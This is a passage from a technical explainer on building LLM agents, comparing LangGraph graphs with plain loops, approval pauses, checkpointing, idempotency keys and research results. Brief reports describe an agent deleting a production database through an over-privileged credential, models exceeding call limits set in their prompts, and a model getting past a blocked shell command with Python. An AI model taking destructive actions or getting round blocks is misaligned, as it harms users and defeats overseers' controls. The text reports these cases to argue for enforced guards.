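A cycle removes that guarantee, and the worst case is a cycle with no way out:

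```
graph.add_edge(START, "research")
graph.add_edge("research", "analyse")
graph.add_edge("analyse", "verify")
graph.add_edge("verify", "analyse")   # nothing leads to END
```

Each edge looks sensible by itself, and LangGraph compiles the graph without reporting a problem. Once the run reaches `analyse`, the two nodes call each other until something outside the graph stops them. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph like this to illustrate an incident in which a runaway system led to a $47,000 bill.

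*The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, by Anhaia, describes four agents that sent one another messages in an internal research tool. Two of them were stuck in a loop for 11 days, with one asking for clarification and the other replying with more instructions. The system had no limit on steps, no budget per conversation and no component that decided when the work was finished. The team noticed only when the invoice arrived.

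The details of this story are shaky. The weekly costs in the account are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658, not $47,000. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) notes that the original story, from a company called GetOnStack, also promotes its product for preventing such failures. The agents also seem to have chosen to keep messaging each other, so the four edges above illustrate the failure but are not the code behind it. The incident is better evidence for spending limits than for any particular kind of graph.

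Software can find a cycle with no exit before the graph runs by searching backwards from the end of the graph. If a run can reach a node that this search can't, the run has no way to get from that node to the end. An exit doesn't guarantee that the run will finish, because the run may never take it. If `check_draft` in the refund graph only compared the two amounts, a model that kept writing $16 could keep the run going forever, even though an edge to `send_email` exists.

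A cycle is guaranteed to stop only if some quantity moves towards a limit on each pass and forces an exit when it reaches that limit. In the refund graph, that quantity is the draft count, which `check_draft` tests on every pass and nothing resets during the run. Chen and colleagues found bugs in open-source code that broke each of these requirements. One loop had a step limit that the run could never reach, another had a failure counter that kept going back to zero, and a third stopped only when the model set a flag.

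LangGraph's super-step limit is a last resort. It now defaults to 10,007 in the Python version, while the JavaScript documentation gives 25. At five cents per model call, the loop above would cost about $500 before the error appeared. A developer who knows that a refund should take about ten steps can set a much lower limit.

A run can also stop without finishing. Chen and colleagues' analyser treats a pause for a person as an acceptable end point, since the run may legitimately wait there. But if nobody ever looks at the request, the customer is left waiting.

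### What 783 workflow bugs look like

The analyser, called APSIS, came out of a larger study. Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 open-source frameworks. They excluded problems with configuration, the environment or the quality of the model, which left 783 *workflow bugs*, where the fault lies in how the developer connected the steps. From 31 of the reports, they derived six categories:

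| Category | What goes wrong | Example | Share APSIS found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A step never starts, or a cycle never ends | No edge leads to a node | 81% |
| Broken data handoffs | A step sends data that the next step can't accept | No later step handles the type of message sent | 84% |
| Misrouted dispatch | A route leads to the wrong place or nowhere | Code routes to `researcher_tool_node`, but the node's name is `researcher_tools` | 88% |
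| Corrupted shared state | Steps overwrite or misread one another's data | Parallel workers write to one field that has no reducer | 81% |
| Unwired subflows | A nested graph doesn't get an input it needs | The outer graph never connects the nested graph's request input | 85% |
| Role and interrupt violations | A step has tools its role shouldn't include, or a pause comes at the wrong point | A manager that should only coordinate turns also has tools | 89% |

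Only about a quarter of the bugs are visible in the graph's topology, the arrangement of its nodes and edges. The rest depend on what the steps do, such as how a field combines two writes or whether an input is required, so a developer could study a correct diagram of the graph and miss most of the bugs. The visible share ranged from 16% for Microsoft's Agent Framework to 49% for Haystack.

To look for both kinds, APSIS translates each workflow into a common format that records its nodes, its edges and facts about their behaviour. It then applies twelve detectors, each a logical pattern. One matches two steps that could run at the same time and write to the same field, where that field keeps only the last value.

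Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 buggy workflows from six frameworks, each paired with its corrected version. It found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its warnings were correct. The frameworks' own validators caught none. With only the patterns that rely on topology, APSIS still found half of the bugs. That is higher than the one-quarter figure, but the two figures measure somewhat different things, because the 135 were a selection of reproducible bugs and the researchers credited each detection to whichever pattern fired.

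Three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4) also reviewed the workflows. They reported a bug in 77% to 88% of the buggy versions, but also in 49% to 67% of the corrected ones. When a report also had to name the right category of bug, the models found only 39% to 44% of the bugs. Newer models may do better, but reviews with this many false alarms are not much help.

Two features of the study suggest that APSIS would do less well in everyday use. First, the study counted only bugs that a program could detect from the workflow's structure or declared behaviour without running the workflow, so the 84% leaves out all other failures. Second, half of the test workflows contained a bug. APSIS flagged 8% of the corrected versions, and if only one workflow in ten were buggy, the same error rates would make just over half of its warnings correct. The check would still be worth running,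 since it takes less than a second.

The strongest evidence for APSIS is that it found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 repositories when run on more than 40 active open-source projects outside the benchmark. Maintainers had fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. Several were in examples that developers copy into their own products. In NVIDIA's agent toolkit, parallel steps wrote summaries to a list with no reducer, so a run could lose a summary or crash. Another project's graph started a node twice because the developer had drawn two edges into it instead of making it wait for both. In the shop's graph, a similar mistake before the payment node could pay a customer twice. Chen and colleagues don't report how many false alarms APSIS raised on these projects.

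### Approval steps in the wrong order

The last category in the table includes approval steps placed at the wrong point. One APSIS pattern looks for a pause that a run can reach before any agent has produced something to review. Suppose the shop's developer put `approve_refund` directly after the start. It would still dominate `issue_refund` and pass the deletion test. But the reviewer would see only the customer's complaint, with no order, policy or amount, and would be approving whatever the agent later decided to do.

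Another pattern matches two consecutive approval steps with no routing between them. The shop might want staff to approve ordinary refunds and a manager to approve only those above $500. If a fixed edge connects the two steps, the manager has to review every refund, even one for a $60 kettle. A refund that staff have rejected also reaches the manager, who might approve it without knowing about the rejection.

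An approval can also come before the agent has finished changing its output. APSIS found that the agent in a Microsoft workshop example revised its answer one last time and returned it without sending the new version to the reviewer. In the shop, this would happen if staff approved an email and the model then revised it before sending. No step that can change the content should come between the approval and the action.

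An agent's permissions also matter. Chen and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a company's production database using an over-privileged credential, with no confirmation step. Even a well-placed approval step fails if the software delivers the answer to the wrong run. In the open-source project OctoBot, runs stored the paused conversation's identifier in a single shared slot, so an approval could resume the wrong conversation. With this bug, a staff member in the shop who approved a $60 refund for one customer could release a $6,000 refund for another.

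## Saving a run, pausing it for a person and resuming it

A staff member might approve a refund within a minute or be away for the weekend. For a short wait, the program can stay in memory. Anthropic's toolkit normally works this way. The developer supplies a function that asks the user, and the agent waits until the function returns, however long that takes. If the process stops because the server restarts or the shop updates its software, the unfinished run is lost. Microsoft warns of the same problem with the in-process runner in its Agent Framework. For a pause of hours, the program has to save the run's state to a database, exit, and rebuild the run when the answer arrives.

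### Monday's question, Tuesday's answer

To pause a run in LangGraph, a developer needs a checkpointer (the component that saves the state), an identifier for the run, and a call to `interrupt` at the point where the run should stop. The shop's approval node could look like this:

```
def approve_refund(state):
    answer = interrupt({
        "question": "Approve this refund?",
        "order": state["order"],
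    })
    return {"approved": answer}

app = graph.compile(checkpointer=database)
run = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "claim-8812"}}

app.invoke({"message": text}, run)         # Monday evening
app.invoke(Command(resume=True), run)      # Tuesday morning
```

LangChain describes what happens between those last two lines:

1. On Monday, the run reaches `approve_refund`, and `interrupt` raises an exception to stop the node.
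2. The runtime catches the exception, saves the state and returns the question to the caller, in this case the shop's web application. The process can now exit.
3. On Tuesday, a member of staff clicks "approve". The application starts the graph again with the same thread ID and a resume command that contains the answer.
4. The runtime loads the saved state and runs `approve_refund` again. This time `interrupt` returns `True` instead of stopping, and the run continues to the payment.

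The thread ID is the only link between the two days. With a different ID, the runtime would find an empty thread and have nothing to resume. If the developer wraps the call in a general error handler, the handler catches the first step's exception before the runtime can, and the run doesn't pause.

According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, the runtime saves a checkpoint after every super-step, whether or not there is an interrupt. It also saves one for the empty state and one for the input, so the seven-step kettle run in the earlier table would leave nine. Each checkpoint contains the values of the state fields, the names of the nodes due to run next, and any unanswered questions. The runtime also saves each node's output when the node finishes, so if `read_policy` crashes while `look_up_order` succeeds, a restart runs only `read_policy`.

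### Approve, edit, reject or reply

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* defines four answers a reviewer can give when an agent loop pauses on a tool call. A developer can build the same four into a graph by adding routes after the approval node.

| Answer | In an agent loop | In the refund graph |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The tool runs as proposed, and the model receives its result | The run goes to `issue_refund` |
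| Edit | The tool runs with the reviewer's changes, and the model receives the result and a note about them | The approval node saves the new amount, and the run goes to `issue_refund` |
| Reject | The tool doesn't run, and the model receives the refusal and any reason | The run goes to `write_email`, which explains the decision |
| Reply | The tool doesn't run, and the model receives the reviewer's words as the tool's result | The run returns to `read_claim` with the reviewer's comment |

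An edit can lead the model to make a mistake, because the conversation still contains its original call. If the model calls a tool to refund $60 and the reviewer changes the amount to $40, the model might issue another call for the remaining $20. By default, LangChain therefore adds a note that a person replaced the call on purpose and that the model should not repeat the original. LangChain also advises reviewers to keep their edits small.

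The reply is for tools whose result is a person's answer, such as one that sends staff a question. It is a bad way to refuse an action because the model receives the text as a successful result. If a reviewer replies "this customer has claimed three times already" to a refund request, the model may treat the refund as completed and tell the customer it went through. A rejection avoids this because the model receives it as an error. LangChain's default rejection message also includes an instruction not to retry the call, but for actions with side effects, LangChain recommends a more specific message. The shop's message could also rule out store credit.

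### A refund paid twice

On resuming, the interrupted node starts again from its first line. LangGraph can resume only from a checkpoint, and checkpoints exist only between super-steps, so it has no record of how far the node had got. This does no harm in `approve_refund`, which does nothing before the pause. But suppose the shop pays small refunds automatically and wants staff to check only the email, and the developer puts both jobs in one node:

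```
def refund_and_email(state):
    pay(order=4417, amount=60)
    answer = interrupt({"question": "Send this?", "draft": state["email"]})
    if answer == "yes":
        send(state["email"])
    return {"refund": 60}
```

On Monday, the node pays $60 and pauses. On Tuesday, staff answer "yes", and the node restarts from the beginning, so it pays another $60 before it reaches the question. This time `interrupt` returns "yes", and the node sends the email. The customer has received $120, but the email mentions $60. The saved state also shows only one $60 refund, because the first pass never reached its `return` line. The shop would find the mistake only in the payment service's records.

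Each further pause in the same node causes another repeat. For example, if the node prompts the person again whenever it can't parse the answer, every new answer runs the payment again.

The first repair is to put the side effect and the pause in separate nodes:

```
def issue_refund(state):
    order = state["order"]
    key = f"refund:{order['id']}:{order['line']}"
    pay(order=order["id"], amount=60, idempotency_key=key)
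    return {"refund": 60}

def approve_email(state):
    return {"email_ok": interrupt({"draft": state["email"]})}
```

The runtime now saves a checkpoint after `issue_refund`, so Tuesday's answer restarts only `approve_email`. Moving the payment below the `interrupt` line would also work if the question were about the payment itself. LangChain's older guide, *Add human-in-the-loop*, recommends either arrangement.

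Even with separate nodes, the process could crash after the payment service has sent the money but before the runtime has saved the checkpoint. On a restart, the runtime would find no record that `issue_refund` had finished and would run it again. In LangGraph, the length of this gap depends on a setting. In "sync" mode, the runtime saves each checkpoint before it starts the next step. In "async" mode, it saves while the next step runs. In "exit" mode, it saves only when the run stops, so a crash while the model is writing the email would also lose the record of the payment. No setting eliminates the gap, because the payment service and the shop's database are separate systems that can't save at the same instant.

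The second repair, the idempotency key, covers this case. The key is a label that the program sends with the payment request. The payment service stores each label it receives, and if the same label arrives again, it returns the original result without making another payment. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once.

The key has to be the same on both passes. A random number generated inside `issue_refund` would change each time, and text written by a model might too, so neither would reliably prevent a second refund. The order number and the item's line number come from the shop's database and stay the same. This key allows one refund per item, so a shop that sometimes refunds an item in two parts would have to add a claim number. If its runs can pause for weeks, the shop should also check how long the payment service stores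 keys. For an email service that doesn't support such keys, the shop could keep its own record of what it has sent, although a crash between sending an email and recording it could still produce a duplicate.

Repeating code can also override a reviewer's decision. LangChain lets developers attach a condition to an approval, such as "ask only if today's refunds exceed $1,000", and evaluates the condition again when the run resumes. Suppose a refund pauses under that rule on Monday evening and an employee rejects it on Tuesday morning. The daily total has reset to zero, so the condition is now false and the agent pays the refund despite the rejection. The condition should depend only on details of the proposed action, such as the refund amount.

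### What can change while the run waits

The checkpoint stores the order as it was on Monday, but the reviewer's approval takes effect on Tuesday. In between, the customer might have phoned the shop and received a refund from someone else. The saved order would still show a $60 kettle with nothing refunded, so the run would refund the customer again. The idempotency key may not prevent this, because the phone refund probably carried a different key or none.

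LangChain advises developers to read prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, before running a step that changes anything. In the shop, `issue_refund` could fetch the order and compare it with the version that the reviewer approved. If the amount already refunded has changed, the run goes back to `approve_refund` with the new facts. The comparison should cover only facts that matter to the decision, or correcting a postcode would send the same refund back to the reviewer. Something could still change between the check and the payment. If the shop needs a withdrawn approval to take effect immediately, the system that moves the money must do the check.

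When a company keeps approvals in another system, such as finance software, the resume command shouldn't count as the approval. LangChain suggests submitting the request in one node, saving its reference number, and pausing in the next node. When the run resumes, it looks up the request's status in that system. If the decision is still pending, the run pauses again without submitting a second request.

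The reviewer may also never answer. LangGraph waits indefinitely. Claude Code can save a pending tool call and exit, with no time limit on the answer, but according to Anthropic's documentation, a routine clean-up deletes the saved session after 30 days by default. In both cases, the developer has to set the deadline. The shop could run an hourly job that finds questions older than two days, passes them to a manager, and after a week resumes the run with a rejection. A missing answer should never count as approval for a payment. The application also has to accept only one answer to each question, in case the reviewer clicks "approve" just as the job sends its rejection.

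Parallel branches can leave several questions waiting for answers at once. If a customer's kettle and toaster both arrive broken, two copies of `approve_refund` may pause at the same time. LangGraph gives each interrupt its own ID, and the application sends back a table that matches IDs to answers. For agent loops, LangChain still defaults to a list of answers in the same order as the questions, but it recommends a newer mode that gives each tool call its own ID, so reordering the answers can't apply the kettle decision to the toaster refund.

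IDs don't prevent every problem. LangChain warns that if an application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their questions still appear to be waiting. If a member of staff then answers those questions again, the tools run twice. The application can avoid this by checking the answers before sending them or by sending them one at a time. An unanswered question also delays the work that follows the other questions in its super-step. If the reviewer approves the kettle but leaves the toaster until Thursday, the kettle's refund has to wait until then because it belongs to the next super-step.

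### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Since every checkpoint remains in storage, a developer can restart a run from any of them. LangChain calls this "time travel", and it is useful for finding out why a run went wrong. Suppose that in the kettle run, the refund was paid and then a badly written email was sent. The developer could return to the checkpoint before `approve_refund`, where the state again shows a refund of zero, but this would not reverse the $60 payment or recall the email.

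LangChain explains that if the developer continues from there, every later node runs again, including model calls, requests to outside services and interrupts. The reviewer would get the same question again, but a second approval would not lead to a second payment, because the key in `issue_refund` identifies the item. A key based on the approval would allow a second payment, since the second approval would produce a new key.

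To undo the payment, the shop needs another action, such as charging the customer's card again, and that action may need its own approval. A developer who only wants to investigate should run the old checkpoint against a test version of the payment service.

### Replaying a log instead

Durable execution engines such as Temporal instead save a run by logging the result of each completed interaction with the outside world. The developer writes the workflow as an ordinary program and puts each of these interactions, such as a payment or a model call, in a separate function called an activity. After a crash, the engine reruns the program from the top, but when the program reaches a completed activity, the engine supplies the logged result instead of running the activity again.

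If the faulty `refund_and_email` were a Temporal workflow, with the payment as an activity, the customer would get $60, because on Tuesday the engine would read the result of Monday's payment from the log instead of paying again. The workflow program has to make the same choices on every replay, so it can't read the clock or call a model directly. LangGraph's log of this kind is very small. It lists only the reviewer's answers within a node and matches them to the questions by position. If the node skips its first question on the second pass, the second question gets the answer to the first.

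Replay doesn't remove the need for idempotency keys. If the machine crashes after a payment goes through but before the engine records it, the engine will normally try the payment again. Temporal makes deadlines easier, because a workflow can stop waiting for an answer after, say, two days, and the timer survives a restart. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* also lists durable workflows as one place where an application can hold work for approval.

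Vendors disagree about how close LangGraph comes to these engines. Chase (2025), in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, names Temporal and a similar product, Inngest, as the projects closest to it. Schneider, in *Still Not Durable*, argues that LangGraph and several rivals save state but leave developers to detect failures, restart runs and prevent duplicates. Schneider co-founded Diagrid, which sells a competing product, but the criticism fits LangChain's own instructions. Another program has to notice a crash and restart the run from its checkpoint. The difference on duplicates is smaller than Schneider suggests, because a payment can run twice under either design.

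Microsoft's Agent Framework saves checkpoints between supersteps, as LangGraph does, but handles a person's answer differently. Microsoft's *Upgrade Guide*, written for a beta version in late 2025, describes a step that sends its question from one function and receives the answer in another, along with the original question. The code before the question doesn't run again when the answer arrives, so a payment made there would happen only once. After a restart from a checkpoint, the framework resends any unanswered questions, and the application has to recognise the repeats so that staff don't see two requests for one refund. A separate package runs the same workflows on Microsoft's own durable execution engine.

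Microsoft also warns that checkpoint storage must be private and trusted, and this applies to any design that stores a run. Someone who could edit the shop's saved state could change `approved` to `True`, or $60 to $600, and the graph would follow its edges as designed and make the payment.

### Pausing a plain loop

To pause an agent loop, the program has to save only the list of messages and the tool call that is waiting. The ten-line loop from the first section could pause like this:

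```
if call.name in NEEDS_APPROVAL:
    save(run_id, messages, pending=call)
    return "waiting for approval"
```

A second function handles the answer, perhaps in another process on another day:

```
def resume(run_id, approved):
    messages, call = load(run_id)
    if approved:
        result = run_tool(call.name, call.arguments)
    else:
        result = "The reviewer rejected this action."
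    messages.append(result)
    continue_loop(run_id, messages)
```

None of the tool's code runs before the pause, so resuming does not repeat any of it. The payment still needs an idempotency key in case of a crash.

The code is harder to write when the model requests several tools in one reply, because the program must record which have run and which are waiting. Claude Code's option to save a call and exit works only when the model requests a single tool. OpenAI's toolkit also handles several requests at once. According to the JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, an application can answer some of the waiting requests and resume, and the run then pauses again for the rest.

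The Python edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* includes an example that saves the paused run to a file and can rebuild it in a different process. If a reviewer approves a tool for the rest of the run, the saved state keeps that approval, so one meant for a $60 kettle could also allow a later refund. The shop may also change its prompts or tools during a long wait. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the run so that the application can resume it with the code that started it.

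A graph mainly adds control over where a run pauses and what happens next. A workflow can have what Microsoft calls "explicit gates at defined points". For example, the shop could have staff review a decision to *refuse* a refund, which involves no risky tool call, so it would never trigger the loop's check. After a rejection, the graph sends the run to `write_email`, whereas the loop leaves the next step to the model.

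A graph library also saves the run after every step. The loop above saves only when it pauses, so a crash while the model is writing the email would lose everything since the approval. A developer could fix that by saving the messages after each tool call. A reviewer can also change the refund amount more easily in a graph, because it is a named field in the state rather than a number somewhere in a long conversation.

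## Whether graphs make agents more reliable than loops

The usual argument that structure makes agents more reliable begins with multiplication. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

```
0.98^20 = 0.67
```

so an agent that looks nearly perfect at each step fails a third of its tasks. Now suppose a check follows each step, catches 80% of the errors and gives the model one more attempt. A step succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if the first is wrong, the check notices, and the second is right:

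```
0.98 + (0.02 × 0.80 × 0.98) = 0.9957
0.9957^20 = 0.92
```

The failure rate falls from 33% to 8%. Graphs suit this kind of checking because a developer can put a check after any node, like the check on email drafts in the refund graph. But a developer can also add checks to an agent loop, in the code that runs the tools. The calculation therefore supports adding checks, and it supports graphs only if they make good checks easier to add.

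### What the calculation leaves out

Errors tend to cluster. Suppose 90% of the shop's customers write clear messages, which the model always handles correctly, and the other 10% write confusing ones, where it gets each step right 80% of the time. The model's average accuracy is still 98% per step, but about 90% of runs now succeed without any checks. In that case, the shop would do better to send the confusing messages to staff than to check every step.

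A second attempt isn't independent of the first either, because the same model with the same prompt may well repeat its mistake. If half of the errors recur on every attempt, the checked run succeeds 78% of the time instead of 92%. An early error can also carry through later steps. If the model misreads which item arrived broken, every later step can be correct for the wrong item, and a check that compares each step only with its own input won't catch the mistake.

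Checks also raise false alarms, which the calculation leaves out. Suppose the check wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and a second rejection stops the run and hands it to staff. Then 84% of runs finish correctly. Fewer runs finish correctly than with no checks once the false alarm rate exceeds about 11%, and at 20% only 36% do. The shop might still use such a check for payments, since a stopped run costs less than a wrong refund.

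Finally, models often correct themselves. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which the surrounding program blocks a shell command. The model reads the error message and does the same job with a line of Python. A loop can recover from many such errors without a developer-written check. Checks are most useful for mistakes that produce no error message, such as refunding $600 instead of $60, because the model then has nothing to react to.

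### Experiments that favour structure

*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a graph for answering questions from a database. Its states covered looking at the tables, writing a query, verifying the answer and handling errors. Each state had its own short prompt, and most moves between states depended on simple rules, such as whether the database had returned an error. On 1,034 tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 63.7% of the time in the graph and 50.7% in a ReAct loop. GPT-4 Turbo scored 69.3% and 60.2%, respectively. In a text-based household game, the graph raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 55.5% to 83.3%.

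Both designs used the same models, and on the database tasks both had at most ten rounds of interaction. The graph used far fewer tokens and cost between a fifth and two-fifths as much as the loop, mainly because the loop resent a long prompt full of worked examples at every step.

Some of the gain came from a better procedure rather than from the graph. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the loop's examples to follow the same workflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate rose to 57.7%, which accounts for more than half of the improvement. The same rewrite slightly lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score, so it doesn't reliably help. They also removed states from the graph one at a time. Success fell by about six points without the state for looking at the tables and by about five without the error-handling state. It fell least, by 1.5 points, without the state where the model verified its own answer, which is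 the step most like the check in the calculation above.

Wei, arguing for graphs, cites a much larger improvement, from 41% to 96%, as evidence that separating planning from execution improves reliability. The figures come from *Routine*, in which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an agent for the human resources department of a company with more than 8,000 employees. The agent had 25 tools and seven procedures, each with four to seven tool calls. GPT-4o made the correct call 41.1% of the time when given only the user's request, and 96.3% when its prompt also contained a written plan for the procedure.

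In both versions of this experiment, the model chose every call and no code enforced the plan, so the experiment doesn't compare a graph with a loop. The model and tools were the same, but the baseline model didn't have the company's procedure, so the result mostly shows that models do better when told what to do. Training can also teach a model the procedure. After Zeng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on 537 examples from the same department, it reached 90.2% with no plan in its prompt.

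The 96% is also a per-call accuracy. The test supplied the correct history before each of 1,148 calls, so one mistake could not lead to another. If errors were independent, 96.3% accuracy per call would mean that 86% of four-call procedures and 77% of seven-call procedures finish without a mistake. GPT-4o produced the answer key by following the written plans, so a model without a plan could be marked wrong for calling the tools in a different but harmless order.

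Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, ran a better-controlled comparison on SOPBench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks with strict operating procedures. The agent should carry out some requests and refuse others. They kept the loop, the domain tools, the simulated customers and the limits on time and actions the same, and gave the model the procedure in three ways:

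- the benchmark's own prose, all of it in the prompt;
- a rewritten version in the style of a computer program, also all in the prompt;
- the rewritten version with a runtime that tracks the model's position and shows it only the current part.

On 125 banking tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 70.4%, 86.4% and 92.8% respectively. Nearly all the improvement came from requests the agent should have refused, where accuracy rose from 69% to 93% and then to 100%. On requests it should have carried out, accuracy was 74%, 72% and 77%. If the same held for the shop, structure would mostly prevent refunds to customers who don't qualify.

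Here too, the better-written procedure improved performance more than the runtime did. Yu and colleagues also wrote the improved procedure in ordinary prose, and the model scored 88.0%, so the program-like format was not essential. The rewrite explained how to verify each condition and which checks had to come first, and a developer could add the same kind of detail to any agent's prompt.

The runtime itself helped strong models and harmed weak ones. Across seven domains, the version with the runtime won 58 of the 77 tasks on which the two rewritten versions gave different results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 75 of 106 with Qwen3.7-Plus. But on the banking tasks, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 75.2% to 48.8%, partly because it kept running checks after it had finished the task. The runtime never blocks an action, so the experiment tests only guidance, and Yu and colleagues warn that irreversible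 actions still need hard guards around the tools.

Structure seems to help only with some kinds of problem. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work out which objects activate a machine, with and without a four-state graph for exploring, combining, evaluating and verifying. Over 1,085 trials, the graph improved reasoning when the machine's rule changed partway through, but gave no reliable benefit when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine responded at random. Only the agent with the graph received written advice for each state, so the advice may explain part of the gain. All four researchers work at the company Amigo AI.

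### Experiments that favour a loop

In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest alternative to running a graph in code, which is to write the whole graph into the prompt and let the model follow it. They compared this with LangGraph versions of the same procedures, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both. A second copy of the model played the customer, and a third judged 200 conversations for each version of each procedure.

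| Procedure | Failures, prompt / LangGraph | Model calls, prompt / LangGraph | Tokens, prompt / LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 nodes) | 11.5% / 24% | 8.7 / 10.8 | 27,700 / 17,600 |
| Zoom technical support (14 nodes) | 0.5% / 9% | 6.9 / 9.4 | 21,400 / 12,500 |
| Insurance claims (55 nodes) | 5% / 17% | 10.0 / 17.3 | 68,100 / 42,900 |

The prompt version failed less often on all three. It used about 1.6 to 1.7 times as many tokens, because every call included the full procedure, and cost 30% to 40% more. GPT-4.1 rescored the conversations and also gave the prompt version higher scores for task success, accuracy and consistency. It found almost no difference in how natural the conversations sounded, which suggests that Claude's strong preference on that point was partly for its own unconstrained style.

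In the LangGraph version, the model received instructions only for the current node, and a separate model call chose the next node at each branch. Each extra call could fail. If every call succeeded 98% of the time, ten calls would all succeed in 82% of conversations and 17 calls in 71%. A wrong choice also affected every later step. If the model misclassified an insurance claim at the start, it went on to ask the wrong questions and reach the wrong decision about coverage.

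At least one of the failures that Dennis and colleagues blame on LangGraph could have happened with any agent. They say it lost track of whether a €2,600 travel budget was per person or for the whole group, but in the transcript, the simulated customer first refers to "€2600 total for 4 people" and then insists that it was per person.

The title is also broader than the experiment supports. In this graph, a model chose every branch. In the refund graph, code compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit, so it can't misjudge the conversation. The agents had no tools, so the experiment couldn't measure whether either version would make a forbidden payment. Dennis and colleagues say that orchestration may still help in systems that use tools and external data, several different models, or weaker models. Their result is good evidence against splitting a conversation into small pieces and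 asking a model to route between them, but it is little evidence about graphs in which code chooses the branches.

Results on coding benchmarks are the other main evidence for loops. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests. With GPT-4o, a fixed pipeline called Agentless solved 38.8% of the issues, while the agent loop SWE-agent solved 23.2%. A later loop of roughly 100 lines, mini-SWE-agent, solved 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.6% with GPT-5.5. Its only tool runs shell commands. *ProgramBench* (2026) compares models using this loop because it has no special tools or prompts that might favour one of them.

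mini-SWE-agent and the much more elaborate OpenHands are often compared, but both are agent loops, so the comparison doesn't test a graph. With the same model, mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% and OpenHands scored 77.6%, which shows that OpenHands' extra tools added little. The scores also show that a strong model can do well without a fixed pipeline. The survey lists no fixed pipeline running on the newest models, so with GPT-5.5 a pipeline might do worse than a loop or slightly better.

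The survey also warns that its figures are not a controlled comparison, since reasoning settings and retry budgets differ between entries. Rombaut declined to benchmark coding agents for a similar reason, because the scores mix an agent's design with its model, prompts and cost limits. The program around the model still seems to matter. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the survey found 20 models with results from at least three agent programs. The median gap between a model's best and worst program was 13.6 points. Those programs differ in their tools and in how they manage the context window, so the gap can't be attributed to graphs or loops.

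*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, argues that most of the machinery in commercial coding agents is unnecessary for scoring well on benchmarks. It adds that SWE-bench gives no credit for preventing destructive actions, recovering from errors or controlling costs, which account for much of what that machinery does. An agent could therefore rank first on the benchmark even if it deleted a customer's files in one run out of a thousand.

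Dhruv and colleagues did measure cost, while translating a physics program from Fortran to C++. They compared two designs in Claude Code, using the same model (Claude Opus 5) and the same tests. In the workflow, many subagents translated files in parallel and another merged the results. In the loop, an author and a reviewer took turns. Both designs translated 15 files in 69 minutes, but the workflow cost $43.68 and the loop $17.76. Each parallel subagent had to read the same background material before translating a small file, which cancelled the benefit of working in parallel.

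That comparison is biased towards the loop, because Claude Code had kept notes from an earlier run that helped it skip difficult files. A second loop run without the notes cost $1.88 per file, about a third less than the workflow's $2.91, though each figure comes from a single run. The "loop" is also more structured than a plain agent loop. A script runs the reviewer after the author and stops after five rounds at most, so in LangGraph it would be a graph with two main nodes and a cycle. The experiment therefore supports a simple structure over an elaborate one.

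### Do better models make graphs unnecessary?

Dennis and colleagues conclude that models "may have outgrown the scaffolding". The argument behind this view has four premises, the last of which usually goes unstated:

1. Developers adopted graphs because models lost track of long procedures.
2. Newer models can follow a whole procedure from the prompt.
3. Graphs have costs of their own, such as extra calls and wrong turns.
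4. Keeping the model on track is all that a graph does.

If all four are true, then at some level of skill a graph costs more than it contributes, and developers should remove it.

Wu and colleagues designed their graph because they thought it was unrealistic to expect a model to always judge its own progress correctly. With GPT-4o, a fixed pipeline clearly beat the loop on SWE-bench, but simple loops with newer models now score far higher than either did.

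It is less clear that newer models can follow a whole procedure reliably. With the procedure in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 0.5% of the Zoom conversations but 11.5% of the travel bookings. Qwen3.7-Plus failed 14% of the banking tasks when given the benchmark's prose. Current models would probably do better, but recent ones still break rules that appear only in a prompt. In Dhruv and colleagues' runs with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the prompt limited each phase to 30 model calls, but one phase reached 67. When they used a different program that enforced its limits in code, no phase exceeded them.

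The drawbacks of a graph depend on its kind. A branch that asks a model where to go next adds a call and may go wrong, while one that compares two dates adds almost no computation or risk of error. The drawbacks also don't always grow as models improve. Yu and colleagues found that step-by-step guidance helped their two strong models and harmed the weak ones. Perhaps a model needs a certain level of skill to use such guidance, in which case better models might make some structures more useful.

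The argument fails because its fourth premise is false. A graph can also enforce an order regardless of the model's skill, as the payment node's single incoming edge does. If a model checks the policy before 99.9% of refunds, a shop that issues 100,000 refunds a year would still pay about 100 of them without a check. A correct graph would prevent all of these, while a better model would only reduce their number.

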